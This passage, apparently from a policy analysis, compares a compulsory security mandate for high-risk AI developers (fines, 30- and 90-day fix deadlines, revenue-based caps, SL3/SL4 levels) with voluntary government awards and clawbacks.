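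Developers cannot decline requirements set by law. Under the compulsory scheme that Mitch and colleagues outline, developers of high-risk models would face fines if they did not fix critical failures within 30 days and moderate ones within 90. Fines for the most serious violations would start at $10 million, with perhaps $5 million more for each day the violation continued, up to a cap such as 2 percent of annual revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, that cap would be about $1.4 billion, nearly seven times what it could lose by repaying a $200 million award.

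That is a much stronger threat than a clawback, because its size depends on the company's revenue instead of the award. A voluntary programme also depends on companies valuing what they get for taking part. Mitch and colleagues note that firms can leave the US system for handling classified contracts if the rules are too burdensome and they don't rely on that work. A leading AI developer with little federal revenue could leave just as easily.

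Mandates also have drawbacks. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules could slow American developers relative to foreign competitors and favour large companies over small ones. Mandates do not ensure full compliance either, and the Pentagon's inspector general found shortfalls among contractors already bound by security rules. A mandate would need inspectors who can find such failures, who would be as hard to recruit as auditors for a grant programme.

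Even the compulsory model would generally aim for SL3 and SL4, not SL5. Congress could set that minimum by law and offer money or in-kind support for protection beyond it. Once the law required SL3, an award condition requiring it would add no cost, so the government would not need to pay for it. Awards could then fund the defences against leading states that companies have the least commercial reason to build. Developers could still refuse these awards, so the terms would need the same care as those of any other voluntary award.
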